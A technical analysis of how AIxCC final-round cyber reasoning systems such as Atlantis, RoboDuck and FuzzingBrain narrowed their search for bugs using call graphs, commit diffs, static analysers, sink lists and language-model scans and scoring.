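Atlantis-Java analysed each harness separately so that it would not steer a fuzzer towards a sink its harness could not reach. In delta mode, it also looked for the harnesses that could reach the changed methods. After two hours, or sooner if the analyses had settled, it could move machines to those harnesses. FuzzingBrain had no such reachability check when it wasted its credits in the rehearsal.

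To find a path to a sink, Atlantis-Java first tried taint analysis, which follows data backwards from the sink to see whether it can come from the harness's input. This is stricter than following calls, because a function can be reachable without receiving any of the attacker's data. Joern's default limit for the analysis was four calls, and raising it usually made the analysis time out or run out of memory. For deeper paths, Atlantis-Java fell back on the call graph. Its developers accepted the many false paths this produced because they believed a model could judge better than static analysis whether a sequence of calls was feasible.

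It then used only the shortest path, because there were too many paths to try and each one added code to the prompt. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this path may not be able to trigger the vulnerability. The code that sets up the dangerous state may also be in a method that is not on the path. If an attempt failed, the system showed the model the complete files along the path and let it choose more code to keep, but only from those files.

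Atlantis-Java kept sinks without a path on record and could analyse them again if the call graph changed. This is a sensible precaution when a graph misses a fifth of known bugs, and it costs almost nothing because the system spends no model credits on these sinks in the meantime.

Another part of Atlantis-Multilang removed code with much less risk. Before showing a harness to a model, it checked which lines the build had compiled and deleted blocks that the project's settings had disabled. Code that was not compiled cannot run on any input, so this filter does not depend on guesses about which functions call which.

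BugBuster used a related filter for fuzzing. Zhang and colleagues report that it applied program slicing, which works out what code can affect a chosen point, and instrumented only the paths that led to sinks. A mistake in this filter does less harm than a mistake in a list of functions given to a model, because the fuzzer can still run code that the slice left out, although it gets no coverage feedback from that code.

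### Hard cases

Some errors arose because the source code did not match what the build produced. SQLite's build combines many source files into one large file, so a function's line number in the compiled program differs from its line number in the repository. Atlantis matched the two by searching for similar text. Several curl harnesses shared the same source path, so Atlantis had to inspect what each one was linked against to tell them apart. Otherwise, it could have attributed one harness's reachable functions to another.

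FuzzingBrain allowed for such errors when it judged SARIF reports. If its analysis found no harness that could reach the reported function, it showed the relevant code to three models and went with the majority instead of rejecting the report outright. This takes only a few model calls for each reported flaw, but doing the same for every function that a call graph leaves out would cancel the saving from the filter.

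A missing call does not always prevent a system from finding a vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues report that function pointers obscured the route to two vulnerabilities planted in curl, a program and library for transferring data over networks. Competing systems found both, but conventional fuzzers triggered neither in the researchers' own test of three runs of up to six hours on 16 cores. The researchers attribute the systems' success mainly to the models' reasoning, because the two teams with traditional directed fuzzing, which steers a fuzzer towards chosen code, found no delta-mode bugs that the other teams missed.

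However, both bugs were in delta challenges, where the supplied diff pointed to the suspicious code. FuzzingBrain's basic delta strategy gave a model the diff and the harness source without consulting a call graph, so a gap in the graph could not have removed the vulnerable function. One of the two bugs was also a backdoor labelled with a hacking-contest-style "flag" string, which probably made it easier to recognise. Full mode has no diff, so if the call graph misses a function called through a pointer, the model never receives that function's code and cannot analyse it.

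## Searching only the code a commit changed

In 32 of the final's 48 scored challenges, a CRS received a diff along with the project, so it could choose where to start without a call graph. Zhang and colleagues report that the diffs containing a planted vulnerability changed between 163 and 1,407 lines. The smallest changed about 0.2% of the code in Commons Compress. Even the largest would be 0.03% of Wireshark.

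A CRS could also run a crashing input on the program from before and after the change. If both versions crashed, the bug was older than the diff and earned no points in delta mode. This check takes a second build and a second run, but it works even if the system has misunderstood the code.

The diff was also evidence that a challenge contained a vulnerability. Of the 32 delta challenges, 24 (75%) contained at least one planted vulnerability, compared with nine of the 16 full challenges (56%).

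### When the faulty code is older than the change

Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchIsland*, a paper on the patching side of Atlantis, that a vulnerability that appears only after a diff can lie outside the code the diff modified.

The invented image library from the previous section can illustrate the difference. Suppose that a long GIF row makes `expand_lzw` write past the end of a buffer. Any of three commits could have made this crash possible:

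- Commit A deletes a length check from `expand_lzw`.
- Commit B adds `decode_gif` to the table of decoders. `expand_lzw` never had a length check, but until now no image file could reach it.
- Commit C raises the maximum width that `read_header` accepts from 4,096 pixels to 65,535. `expand_lzw` still uses a buffer with room for 4,096.

| Commit | Functions modified | Does the diff show the code that overflows? |
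|---|---|---|
| A | `expand_lzw` | Yes |
| B | None, only a table entry | No |
| C | `read_header` | No |

In all three cases, an input crashes the new version but not the old one. A model that reads only the modified functions has a good chance of finding the vulnerability in commit A. Commit B gives it no modified function to read. In commit C, it sees one number replaced by another and has to find which other functions rely on the old limit.

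Zhang and colleagues describe the delta challenges as having vulnerabilities within the diff, so most of the planted bugs probably resembled the one in commit A. They do not report how many were exceptions.

### Commit histories in the semifinal

In the semifinal, a CRS had to search a series of commits and name the one that introduced each bug. According to the blog post that Team Atlanta published after the semifinal, the organisers had first planned to ask instead for each bug's category in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software flaws.

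The organisers' example from the Linux kernel shows why answers naming the type of vulnerability would have been hard to mark. The kernel allocated a buffer using one length from a network message and filled it using another. Team Atlanta notes that this bug could count as a heap buffer overflow, an out-of-bounds write or a failure to validate input. A commit identifier is much easier to mark as right or wrong.

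A CRS could start from a crash and work back to the commit that introduced the bug. The usual tool for this is `git bisect`, which performs a binary search. Given a version that does not crash and a later one that does, it tests the version halfway between them, discards the half that cannot contain the change, and repeats. Searching n commits takes about log₂ n tests, so 100 commits take at most seven. The CRS could test the organisers' large first commit first, because a crash there meant the bug was old and did not count.

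Bisection doesn't require knowing which lines are faulty. In the image library, it would correctly identify whichever of commits A, B and C had made the crash possible. But *Time Travel* (2025), a paper on adding language models to bisection, notes that the procedure assumes tests that behave the same way every time and failures that persist once they appear.

Suppose that commit 30 of 100 introduces a bug, commit 45 disables the file format involved, and commit 70 enables it again. Bisection tests commit 50 first, and the program doesn't crash. It then searches only the later half and wrongly identifies commit 70 as the source of the bug. In *Time Travel*'s experiments, searches succeeded 80.6% of the time even with a model's help.

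Every test also requires a build. Team Atlanta said that building, booting and bisecting the kernel took substantial time, and suggested that the final allow more time for larger projects. The team had used a simple form of bisection in the semifinal and thought it needed a lot of improvement.

The alternative was to start from the commits and look for crashes. The simplest way was to give a model each commit in turn and ask for new bugs, but Theori rejected this because the model would not have the surrounding code. Models also tend to report bugs in harmless changes. *LLMBisect* (2025), which uses models to trace known bugs to commits, reports that models wrongly label many commits as the source of a bug and give inconsistent answers.

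Such errors would have been expensive with a budget of $100 per project. If five commits in a history of 100 contain bugs, and a model flags all five along with a fifth of the harmless ones, the CRS has 24 commits to search. It can spend about $4 on each, and 19 of them are harmless.

Before the organisers explained the format, Team Atlanta considered comparing the supplied kernel with the official version so that its system could look at the modified parts first. The semifinal's commit history made this unnecessary. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) reports that the systems also found one real bug in SQLite, but the commit rule gave no credit for bugs already in the base code.

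### One diff in the final

The final replaced the series of commits with a single diff, a format the organisers introduced gradually. According to Kim and colleagues, the first rehearsal, in April 2025, had two delta challenges with 48 hours for each. The second rehearsal allowed eight hours, and the third allowed six, as in the final.

In the final, a single diff could contain several planted vulnerabilities, whereas the semifinal's rules allowed at most one per commit. The 24 diffs with planted bugs contained 30 in total, so a system that stopped searching a diff after its first success could miss some.

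The smaller scope also made it practical to read the code more carefully. Theori (2025) explains in *AI Cyber Challenge and Theori's RoboDuck* that in full mode the codebases were too large for agents to search, so the first pass had to use single model calls. In delta mode, RoboDuck could give the diff to an agent from the start. The agent can in principle look up the callers of a changed function or the size of a buffer, information that a commit alone had lacked in the semifinal.

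### Theori's two agents

RoboDuck ran two of these agents in parallel. One received the complete diff, and the other received a version without code that the build did not appear to use. RoboDuck identified that code by examining how the project compiled. Zhang and colleagues describe the pruning as a filter on files that the compiler did not use.

Real diffs often include files that do not run when a Linux build executes a fuzz harness. A change to a portable C library, for example, may touch its Windows code, tests, documentation and example programs. Removing these files shortens the prompt and prevents the agent from reporting bugs that could not earn points. Like Atlantis-Multilang's removal of disabled blocks, this filter is also safer than one based on a call graph.

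However, a file can affect a program without being compiled. If a diff changes a build script so that the GIF decoder becomes part of the program, as a variant of commit B might do, a filter that keeps only compiled files could remove the one line that matters. The agent with the complete diff would still receive that line. Running both agents roughly doubles the work of reading the diff, but this added little because diffs that contained a planted bug had at most 1,407 changed lines.

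Theori says that this analysis produced far fewer false positives than its scans of whole codebases and attributes the difference to the reduced scope, but it gives no figures. The lower count is partly to be expected, because a model that reads 1,000 lines has fewer chances to be wrong than one that reads a million. Theori doesn't say whether a larger share of the bugs its agents reported were real.

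RoboDuck's agents had the task of looking for bugs that the change caused, which left them free to report none.

### FuzzingBrain's prompt

FuzzingBrain's basic delta prompt had the model assume that the commit was vulnerable. Sheng and colleagues quote its opening: "The provided commit introduces a vulnerability." The model then had to write an input that would trigger the vulnerability through a given harness. The prompt also included the diff, the harness source, and advice for the language and the sanitizer, such as looking for buffer overflows when the build used AddressSanitizer.

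The model answered with a Python script that wrote the input to a file. FuzzingBrain ran the script and passed the file to the harness. If nothing crashed, the next message contained the harness's output and a record of which functions and branches had run, with three lines of source on either side of each branch. It also included suggestions of what to reconsider, which in the paper's example are other input formats, edge cases, the functions modified in the commit, boundary conditions and step-by-step reasoning. The example does not mention that the commit might be harmless or that the harness might be unable to reach it.

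An advanced strategy added several things to this loop:

- The model wrote five inputs per attempt instead of one. With five models and up to five attempts each, one pass could produce 125 inputs for a single build.
- Separate prompts covered different kinds of weakness, with ten categories for C and 15 for Java.
- The prompt included the full source of every modified function, up to 2,000 lines per function.
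- The prompts used call paths to the modified functions, with the same cap of 20 as in full mode.

The full source helps when the diff shows only a few lines of a long function and the missing check belongs elsewhere in that function. The call paths help the model write an input that reaches the changed code. With commit C, though, a call path to `read_header` ends there, at the function that accepts the larger width, so the model still has to find `expand_lzw` on its own. The coverage record might show `expand_lzw` if an earlier attempt happened to be a GIF file.

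After FuzzingBrain had a PoV, it also used the diff to decide what to repair. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), which uses AIxCC's Java delta challenges as its test set, calls the diff an explicit signal for locating the fault, although the patching system still has to work out the cause from the rest of the code.

One of FuzzingBrain's patching strategies relied entirely on that signal. It treated every function in the diff as vulnerable and asked a model to rewrite them, without first identifying the faulty one. The strategy suits commit A. For commit C, it could restore the old width limit, which would stop the crash but also undo the change the developers wanted. For commit B, it has no function to rewrite. Another strategy combined the modified functions with others that a model had chosen using the crash log, so it could cover all three commits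 with little extra work.

The team's later system is more cautious. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a delta mode that analyzes only the modified functions that a harness can reach. The system proposes suspected bugs, checks them, and only then tries to write inputs that trigger them, so it can reject every suspicion before spending money on inputs. It also keeps commit messages and comments, which may explain what the developer intended.

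If the call graph is missing a call, the reachability filter can now hide the changed code from the model, which could not happen with the original delta prompt.

### What the other teams did with the diff

Zhang and colleagues also record, in less detail, which parts of each system used the diff. Atlantis, RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain, Lacrosse and Shellphish's Artiphishell all used it to find candidate bugs. Buttercup had no separate step for listing candidates, so its PoV-writing agent received the diff and chose what to attack. The PoV-writing agents in the other systems that had them did the same.

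RoboDuck and Lacrosse also used the diff to write patches for bugs they had not managed to trigger. This was a reasonable risk in delta mode, where a patch could earn three times as many points as a PoV and the faulty code was probably within a few hundred lines.

A diff can guide both fuzzers and models. Atlantis-Java, for example, used it to choose which harnesses should get more machines. BugBuster came second on PoV points without using models to identify bugs, so a system could do well in the round as a whole without having a model read the diff.

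### Diffs with no planted bug

The organisers included eight delta challenges with no planted vulnerability so that systems could look for naturally occurring bugs. The diffs in these challenges were much larger than in the other delta challenges. They ranged from 3,200 changed lines in a libavif challenge to more than a million in one for Mongoose, an embedded web server.

The Mongoose diff was larger than Mongoose itself, which has 364,000 lines of code. This is possible because diffs count deleted lines as well as added ones and can include files that aren't code. The project built in 16 seconds, the shortest time in the round, so the compiler probably never processed most of the diff's million lines. Removing lines that weren't compiled would have helped far more on this diff than on the ones with planted bugs, where there was little to remove.

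At a rough guess of ten tokens per line, the Mongoose diff would be about ten million tokens long. The largest context window Theori mentioned in 2024 was two million tokens. FuzzingBrain's limit of 2,000 lines applied to each function separately, so it did not limit the length of the whole prompt. If the model provider rejected a prompt that large, the false statement at the top had no effect.

The smallest of the eight diffs, at about 32,000 tokens, would have fitted easily. For that diff, the model would have read that the commit introduced a vulnerability and kept trying to trigger one. FuzzingBrain stopped early only if it succeeded, so on a harmless diff it used up every attempt or ran until the time limit.

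Libavif, an image library, has eight harnesses. FuzzingBrain's rules for the final allowed two sanitizers on a project of that size, which makes 16 builds. With up to 60 minutes of model use per build, the system could have used 16 hours of model time looking for a bug that did not exist, while a challenge with an easy bug might have needed only a few minutes.

Even when a challenge contained a bug, the prompt misled any worker whose harness could not reach the bug. Work wasted this way had helped exhaust the team's OpenAI credits in a rehearsal. This problem probably used more model time than the eight diffs without planted bugs, because it could occur in any project with several harnesses.

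FuzzingBrain submitted an input only after it had crashed the harness, so a false premise could lead the model to report a nonexistent bug but did not directly produce false PoVs.

The system had no comparable safeguard for patches without a PoV. If FuzzingBrain had found no PoV halfway through a challenge, it used a strategy called XPatch, which gave a model the modified functions and told it that at least one was vulnerable. The system then ran libFuzzer on the patched program for 60 seconds and accepted the patch if nothing crashed. By that point the fuzzer had usually been running for hours without a crash, so another minute without one was almost no evidence that the patch had fixed anything. If the commit had introduced no vulnerability, nearly any patch that compiled would have passed.

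XPatch also assumed that each challenge had exactly one vulnerability, and it submitted at most three patches. Only 23.3% of FuzzingBrain's 60 counted patches were correct, but Zhang and colleagues found that the failures came mostly in bursts on one or two challenges. Given its three-patch limit, XPatch is an unlikely cause of the low accuracy.

Under the scoring rules, such mistakes lost teams almost no points, because the accuracy multiplier applied to each challenge separately and a team usually had no points to lose in a challenge with no planted bug. FuzzingBrain also finished the round with three quarters of its model credits unspent, so the time its models wasted on harmless diffs did it little harm.

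If the system had first asked the model whether the diff contained a bug, a wrong "no" could have lost it a PoV, a patch and the bonus for bundling them, worth up to 12 points together. Three quarters of the diffs contained bugs and there was money to spare, so it made sense to assume that one was there. The same prompt would be a poor choice if only one diff in 100 contained a bug, or if a person had to check every patch.

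### Whether size gave the answer away

The eight diffs without planted bugs were all larger than the 24 with them, so any cut-off between 1,407 and 3,200 changed lines would have separated the two groups. If size were unrelated to whether the organisers planted a bug, the chance of the eight largest diffs being the eight without one would be 1 in C(32, 8), or about 1 in 10.5 million.

The pattern probably comes from how the organisers made the challenges. Someone who plants a bug by hand has to write a plausible change around it, and will rarely write 3,000 lines. The larger diffs may have been real changes between two versions of a project, which would suit a search for bugs that nobody planted, but Zhang and colleagues do not say where these diffs came from.

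A team could have exploited the pattern only by noticing it before the scored round. The rehearsals used different challenges that mirrored that round, but the published accounts don't give diff sizes for those challenges. Neither Theori nor FuzzingBrain's team mentions a rule based on diff size.

Such a rule would have helped less than its accuracy suggests. If both budgets were split evenly, skipping the eight large diffs would have saved about $20,000, but no team ran out of money. A team that skipped them would also have missed any unplanted bugs they contained, and those scored as much as planted ones. A CRS could more sensibly have used diff size to decide what to work on first, or when to switch from telling the model there is a bug to asking whether there is one.

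Short diffs helped even the teams that ignored diff size. Every diff with a planted bug was short enough to fit in one prompt, at 14,000 tokens or less by the same rough estimate. FuzzingBrain could therefore include the whole change and never had to choose among the modified functions. With a diff of 100,000 lines, the CRS would still need a way to decide which of several thousand functions to examine first, even though any new bug would be related to the change.

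## Producing bug candidates with static analysers and single-pass model scans

In full mode, a CRS had no diff to start from, and the call graph could still leave thousands of functions to examine. The 16 full-mode projects total about 8.4 million lines of code, by the sizes Zhang and colleagues list. If an average function has 25 lines, they contain about 334,000 functions. Theori puts the cost of having an agent investigate one suspected bug at about $0.50, so one investigation per function would cost $167,000, more than three times the model budget for the whole round.

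Five of the seven finalists therefore made a cheaper first pass over the code to list bug candidates. Each candidate identifies a place in the code, and may also include the type of error and an explanation of how an input could cause it. Teams lost no points for wrong candidates, so the first pass could produce many of them, as long as it missed few real bugs and the system had the budget to sort through the list.

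Zhang and colleagues record where each system got its candidates, apart from diffs and SARIF reports:

| System | Sources of candidates |
|---|---|
| Atlantis | Models, CodeQL, lists of sinks |
| RoboDuck | Models, Infer |
| FuzzingBrain | Models |
| Artiphishell | Models, CodeQL, Semgrep, entropy |
| Lacrosse | Models |

Three of the five added conventional static analysis, which examines code without running it and uses no model credits.

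### Infer and the operations it cannot prove safe

Theori chose Infer, a static analyser from Meta, because it supports several languages and doesn't need new rules for each project. Infer works out which values a variable can have and follows them from one function into the next, so it can check whether a pointer might be null or an array index might be too large.

In the invented image library, `read_header` limits widths to the 4,096 pixels that the buffer in `expand_lzw` can hold. An analyser that follows the width from one function to the other can prove that every write stays inside the buffer. If a commit raises the limit to 65,535, the analyser can detect that some writes may go past the end of the buffer.

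However, `load_image` calls the decoder through a function pointer. If the analyser loses track of the width at that call, it must assume the width could be anything. It then can't prove that the write is safe, so it reports a possible overflow even when the limit is 4,096. That report may look just like the one for the real bug.

Infer generally reports an operation when it cannot prove the operation safe, which happens often in real projects. Theori found that about 99.9% of the reports were false positives. Theori also found that Infer missed real bugs because of faults in its own code, especially in its overflow checks. The team fixed some of these faults for the competition.

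At that rate, 10,000 reports contain about 10 real bugs. Someone picking reports at random would have to check about 670 for an even chance of finding a real bug. At three minutes per report, a person would need 500 hours to check the whole list. At $0.50 per report, using an agent would cost $5,000, more than five times an equal share of the final's model budget for one challenge.

The 99.9% is the share of Infer's reports that are false, not the share of safe code that Infer flags. The full-mode challenges had 33 planted vulnerabilities in roughly 334,000 functions, so a function chosen at random had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing one. An Infer report had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, which is ten times better. The comparison is rough, because Theori did not measure the false-report rate on the final's challenges alone and ran Infer only on C. But it helps explain why the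 team still considered Infer valuable, since RoboDuck could score each report for about a tenth of a cent.

Theori also says that the 99.9% figure depended on its own workflow and criteria, but doesn't define them. If the criteria followed the competition's rules, a correct report about code that no harness could reach would have counted as false. A developer who wanted to fix every flaw might then have found more than ten of the 10,000 reports useful.

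Infer has to monitor compilation to analyse code. This was simple enough for C, but Theori did not get the Java version into its submitted system, RoboDuck, so RoboDuck relied on models alone for its static candidates in Java. It still earned 31.6 points for PoVs on Java projects, more than any other finalist, according to Zhang and colleagues.

### Rules and entropy

Shellphish's Artiphishell gets some of its bug candidates from CodeQL and Semgrep, which search code for predefined patterns. CodeQL uses queries to describe these patterns, and Semgrep uses code templates. *QRS* (Tsigkourakos and Patsakis, 2026) criticises both tools for needing experts to write the queries, finding only the patterns in those queries and producing too many false positives.

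Suppose a rule reports any write whose length comes from the input file, unless the program first compares that length with a limit. If a commit deletes the only length check in the image library, the rule reports the write. If the commit instead raises the limit from 4,096 to 65,535, the rule reports nothing because the comparison is still there. Infer's approach can catch this mistake because it compares the new limit with the size of the buffer.

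Rules can also produce too many results to review. In *Vulnhalla*, the security company CyberArk describes running only the CodeQL queries it considered critical on a few repositories. At three minutes per result, one researcher would have needed more than two years to review the output, which implies about 80,000 results at 2,000 working hours a year. CyberArk was arguing for adding a language model to CodeQL and may have picked repositories that made the problem look large, but a wider set of queries would have produced even more results.

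Combining tools finds bugs that any single tool would miss, but it also adds together their false positives. Artiphishell dealt with this by weighting the votes of its tools and models. Combining tools makes the most sense when they fail for different reasons. In the image library, for example, a rule and a value analysis do so. CodeQL and Semgrep are more likely to miss the same bugs, because both depend on patterns that someone has to think of first.

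Zhang and colleagues list entropy as another source in Artiphishell but do not explain how the team used it. Entropy measures how unpredictable a sequence is, so a system could use it to flag code that looks unlike the rest of the project, or strings that look encrypted. Either might help find bugs that organisers had planted by hand, but without a definition, readers cannot tell which kinds of bug the measure favoured.

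### Sink lists in Atlantis-Java

Team Atlanta's Java module started from a list of dangerous operations instead of looking for mistakes. Kim and colleagues explain the reasoning with a backdoor that the organisers planted in Jenkins for the semifinal. To exploit it, an input has to meet several conditions:

1. The web request contains a header named `x-evil-backdoor`.
2. The header's value has the same SHA-256 hash as the phrase "breakin the law".
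3. The command that the program receives is not empty.
4. The command is `jazze`, the name that Jazzer watches for when it tests for command injection.

The program passes the command to `ProcessBuilder`, a Java class that starts other programs. This call is the sink, and a search for the class name finds it immediately. Reaching the call is much harder for a fuzzer, because random changes would have to produce the exact 15-character phrase. The program compares hashes, so a guess with 14 correct characters looks no better than one with none. A model that reads the code can copy the phrase from it.

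Atlantis-Java used CodeQL to search the project for calls to sinks. It started with Jazzer's built-in list and added methods from vulnerability benchmarks, research papers and other static-analysis tools. The team kept its additions in configuration files, so extending the list required no new analysis code. Atlantis-Java targeted every sink in the source tree in full mode, the sinks affected by the change in delta mode, and the sinks at the reported location for a SARIF report. The rest of the module could then work the same way in all three cases.

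The path-based PoV generator had separate parts for finding sinks, finding paths to them and writing inputs. It found the paths with the taint analysis and call graphs described earlier. Other tools used the same list of sinks. Atlantis-Java aimed its directed fuzzers only at sinks that no input had reached yet, and ExpKit tried to trigger bugs at sinks that some input had reached.

To connect these tools, the team modified Jazzer to detect when an input reached a sink and save that input with a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress at that moment. The team called these inputs "beep seeds". In the Jenkins example, a beep seed would already contain the right header and phrase, along with a harmless command. A model or fuzzer would only have to replace the command with `jazze`.

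Atlantis-Java used the status it recorded for each sink to decide what to work on next. This gave it a measure of progress that ordinary coverage doesn't provide, because a normal Java fuzzer treats a new branch in a logging routine the same as a new branch on the way to `ProcessBuilder`.

A sink is a weak bug candidate because a list of sinks contains no evidence of a mistake. Programs open files and start other programs for good reasons, so most sinks are harmless. The method works only if the system has the resources to analyse many of them and can recognise the harmless ones quickly.

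### Why sinks suit Java better than C

Java checks every array access at runtime and throws an exception if an index is too large, instead of overwriting other data, so the memory errors that dominate C are rare in ordinary Java code. Many of the serious bugs that remain involve a program passing an attacker's data to a powerful method. In path traversal, for instance, an attacker supplies a file name like `../../secret`, which leads out of the directory the program is supposed to use. The attack works only if the program passes that name to a method that accesses files, and those methods have known names.

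Kim and colleagues give similar examples for commands, network requests, page templates and deserialization (rebuilding objects from stored data). Jazzer checks many of the same methods for signs of an attack, so a list of sinks roughly matches the places where the competition's tools could detect an attack.

C has dangerous functions too. In *Comparing AI against traditional static analysis tools to highlight buffer overflows*, the security consultancy NCC Group describes its tool with a fixed list of them, including `memcpy`, which copies a block of memory, and `sprintf`, which writes formatted text into a buffer. But whether a call to `memcpy` is safe depends on the size of the destination, which the program may have set in another function. The dangerous step may also be a plain assignment instead of a function call. For example, `expand_lzw` could overflow its buffer with `row[i] = pixel`.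 Adding every array write to the list would flag that line, but it would also flag a large part of any C program.

Use-after-free bugs have the same problem. noperator, a security researcher who searched for them with language models, notes that a simple text search finds the calls that free memory, but that it is hard to follow the freed object through other functions to a later use. Most of the analysis tools noperator tested needed to compile the code to some degree, so they couldn't be used on isolated files or broken snippets. Compilation was less of an obstacle in AIxCC, which provided ready-made build files.

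Sink lists also miss some Java bugs. According to Zhang and colleagues, six of the 23 planted Java vulnerabilities made PDFBox, a PDF library, run too long or use too much memory when a single harness extracted text. Atlantis-Java treated regular expressions as sinks, which covers one common cause of very slow processing, but an infinite loop can consist entirely of harmless operations, so it may contain no comparable method name to search for.

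### Two kinds of single-pass scan

In a single-pass scan, a model receives some code and lists suspected bugs in a single response. It cannot look up a definition or run a test. An agent can do both, but each step requires another model call, usually with the earlier steps included in the prompt. Theori therefore did not use agents for the first pass over a whole codebase.

Reading the code this way costs little. At ten tokens per line, the 16 full-mode projects contain about 84 million tokens. Claude 3 Haiku, the cheapest model in the semifinal, cost $0.25 per million input tokens, so reading everything once would cost about $21. A model at twenty times the price would cost about $420. These estimates exclude the instructions in each prompt and the model's answers.

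RoboDuck scanned the code in two ways, using two different models for each. One scan gave the model a single function with little else, while the other gave it several complete files at once. Unlike Infer, the scans do not need a build, so they can start immediately, continue when a build fails, and work on both C and Java. However, because they read raw source, they may report bugs in code that the build leaves out.

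Scanning one function at a time lets the model focus on a small piece of code. This suits mistakes that are visible within the function, such as a loop that runs one step too far. A model might flag the Jenkins backdoor from the header's name alone. But the scan doesn't show what a function's callers have already checked. If the model receives only `expand_lzw`, the missing length check looks equally suspicious whether or not `read_header` limits the width. The model has to report both cases or neither, much like Infer when it loses track of a value.

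This scan also repeats its instructions for every function. A 25-line function is about 250 tokens long, so 500 tokens of instructions triple the input cost. When a prompt contains several files, the instructions are a negligible share of it.

A prompt with several files can include both the width limit in `read_header` and the buffer in `expand_lzw`. The model can then detect that 65,535 pixels will not fit into a buffer for 4,096, or that the limit makes the missing check harmless, but it has to find that relationship among thousands of other lines. Theori noted after the semifinal that models tend to perform worse when a prompt fills much of their context window, the maximum amount of text they can process at once. The single-function scan is therefore worth running too, even though both scans cover the same code.

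The larger scan can find a bug that spans two files only if both files are in the same prompt. If the system randomly divides a project's 100 files into ten groups of ten, two particular files have about a 9% chance of being in the same group. In a project the size of Wireshark, random grouping would separate nearly every pair of files.

Theori says that RoboDuck carefully selected files so that code likely to be related shared a prompt, but its post does not give the rule. cr0nu3's *Roboduck LLM Fuzzer Review, How the Theori Team Builds Effective AI Agents* identifies `crs/analysis/full.py` in the released code as the file for these scans. The rule affects which bugs the scan can find. For example, grouping files by directory would probably keep an image decoder with its header parser, but could separate both from a shared memory library elsewhere in the project. Following calls instead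 would include the library, but could leave out the decoder if the program reaches it through a function pointer.

Running each scan with two models should find more bugs than running it with one. If each model found half of the bugs and their misses were unrelated, together they would find three quarters. But both models are likely to miss some of the same difficult bugs, so the gain would be smaller. A second model also adds false positives, although a candidate that both models report may be more likely to be a real bug.

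Theori reports that the scans found several bugs that traditional techniques had missed. It says their false-positive rate was high and depended on the model and the type of scan, but gives no number. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the models' candidates were more likely to be real bugs than Infer's, or which of the two scans contributed more.

This kind of search could also find bugs that nobody had planted. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* describes a practice-round challenge based on SQLite, with about 330,000 lines of C and a harness that ran any SQL query. RoboDuck's agents found many unintended ways to crash the program. Most were not security problems, but at least two were. The fuzzers contributed nothing to these finds, so the leads presumably came from Infer or the model scans.

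### What changed after the semifinal

Theori described its semifinal system as a combination of conventional static and dynamic analysis that used models to make both more effective. In its 2025 account, the team said it had taken an "LLM-first" approach from the outset, with fuzzing and static analysis as backup. The two descriptions differ in emphasis, but RoboDuck clearly relied more on models by the final, when it had them read whole codebases, which the team had ruled out in 2024.

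Money explains part of the change. The $130 estimate for reading the Linux kernel implies about 520 million tokens, six times the total for all 16 full-mode projects in the final. The average model budget per challenge in the final was also more than nine times the semifinal's. Another reason is that systems in full mode had no list of commits to narrow the search, so they needed some other way to cover the whole project.

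The single-function scan still lacked context, which had been Theori's other objection in 2024, and grouping related files solved only part of the problem. But the scan no longer had to determine whether a suspected bug was real. RoboDuck could record the suspicion and, if it looked promising, have an agent look up the callers and buffer sizes later. Theori expected as many as tens of thousands of reports per task, so most would never reach the agent.

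## Ranking functions and bug candidates with language models

In a full-mode challenge, a CRS could have thousands of reachable functions or tens of thousands of reported bugs to consider, but only enough money to investigate some of them. The five finalists that collected bug candidates all shortened their lists partly on the basis of language models' judgements.

Some systems had a language model rank functions by how likely they were to contain a bug, while others had it rank bug candidates by how likely they were to be real. Checking a candidate is usually easier because it includes a location and a type of error, whereas a model that ranks functions has to identify possible errors itself.

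Ranking functions and ranking bug candidates also differ when one function contains several bugs. Zhang and colleagues describe five vulnerabilities planted in the network proxy shadowsocks-libev, all buffer overflows on different lines of the same function. A ranking of functions lists that function once, so a system that moves on after the first crash misses the other four bugs. A ranking of candidates can list all five separately, unless the system merges similar reports.

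Ranking can give each item a score or only put the items in order. Either way, the CRS needs a cut-off for how far down the list to go. If it keeps a fixed share, such as the top 20%, it will keep some items even when a project contains no bugs, and seven of the 16 full-mode challenges had no planted bugs. If it keeps only items above a fixed score, it can keep none, but a given score must then mean the same thing in every project.

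### RoboDuck's one-token score

RoboDuck ranked candidates. Theori had a model classify each report by writing a single token, "likely" or "unlikely". A language model chooses each token from a set of probabilities, and some providers return the logarithms of those probabilities along with the text. RoboDuck used these log-probabilities instead of the word itself to calculate a score between 0 and 1. Theori's post does not give the formula, but a natural one is

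s = p(likely) / (p(likely) + p(unlikely))

Suppose the model gives "likely" a probability of 0.30 and "unlikely" 0.60 for one report, and 0.05 and 0.85 for another, with the rest spread over other tokens. The scores are 0.33 and 0.06, which rank the first report well above the second. A system that recorded only the most probable answer would treat them as equal, because that answer is "unlikely" for both. The difference matters when nearly all reports are false, because most of the real bugs may be among the reports the model would label "unlikely".

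The same prompt does not always produce the same probabilities. Theori attributes this to the way providers run mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. RoboDuck therefore took several samples for each report and averaged them.

Scoring cost about $0.001 per report, which is too little for the model to reason in writing before it answers or look up the code that calls a suspicious function. RoboDuck left that work to an agent that could browse the source code, at about $0.50 per report. The agent decided whether each report was valid and added detail to the ones it accepted. Zhang and colleagues note that the agent could also call the log-probability classifier as a tool.

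RoboDuck sent accepted reports to its PoV writer and its patch writer at the same time. Three models attempted each PoV in parallel and stopped when one succeeded, so a false report that the agent accepted could waste the work of all three models and the patch writer.

### What the two stages cost

The agent investigated the top 20% of the scored reports, or as many as a budget cap for the task allowed. Without the cap, n reports cost

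n × ($0.001 + 0.2 × $0.50) = $0.101 × n

The average share of the final's model credits was about $943 per challenge, enough to cover roughly 9,300 reports. The table shows the results for shorter and longer lists.

| Reports | Cost of scoring | Agent on the top 20% | Total | Share the agent can investigate for $943 in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 | $100 | $101 | 20%, with money left over |
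| 9,300 | $9 | $930 | $939 | 20% |
| 40,000 | $40 | $4,000 | $4,040 | 4.5% |

If the agent had investigated every report, $943 would have covered only about 1,900. With scoring, the same money covers five times as many. But Theori expected tens of thousands of reports, so the cap, rather than the 20% rule, determines how many the agent investigates. The $943 also has to pay for PoVs and patches. If half goes to them, the money for filtering runs out at about 4,700 reports.

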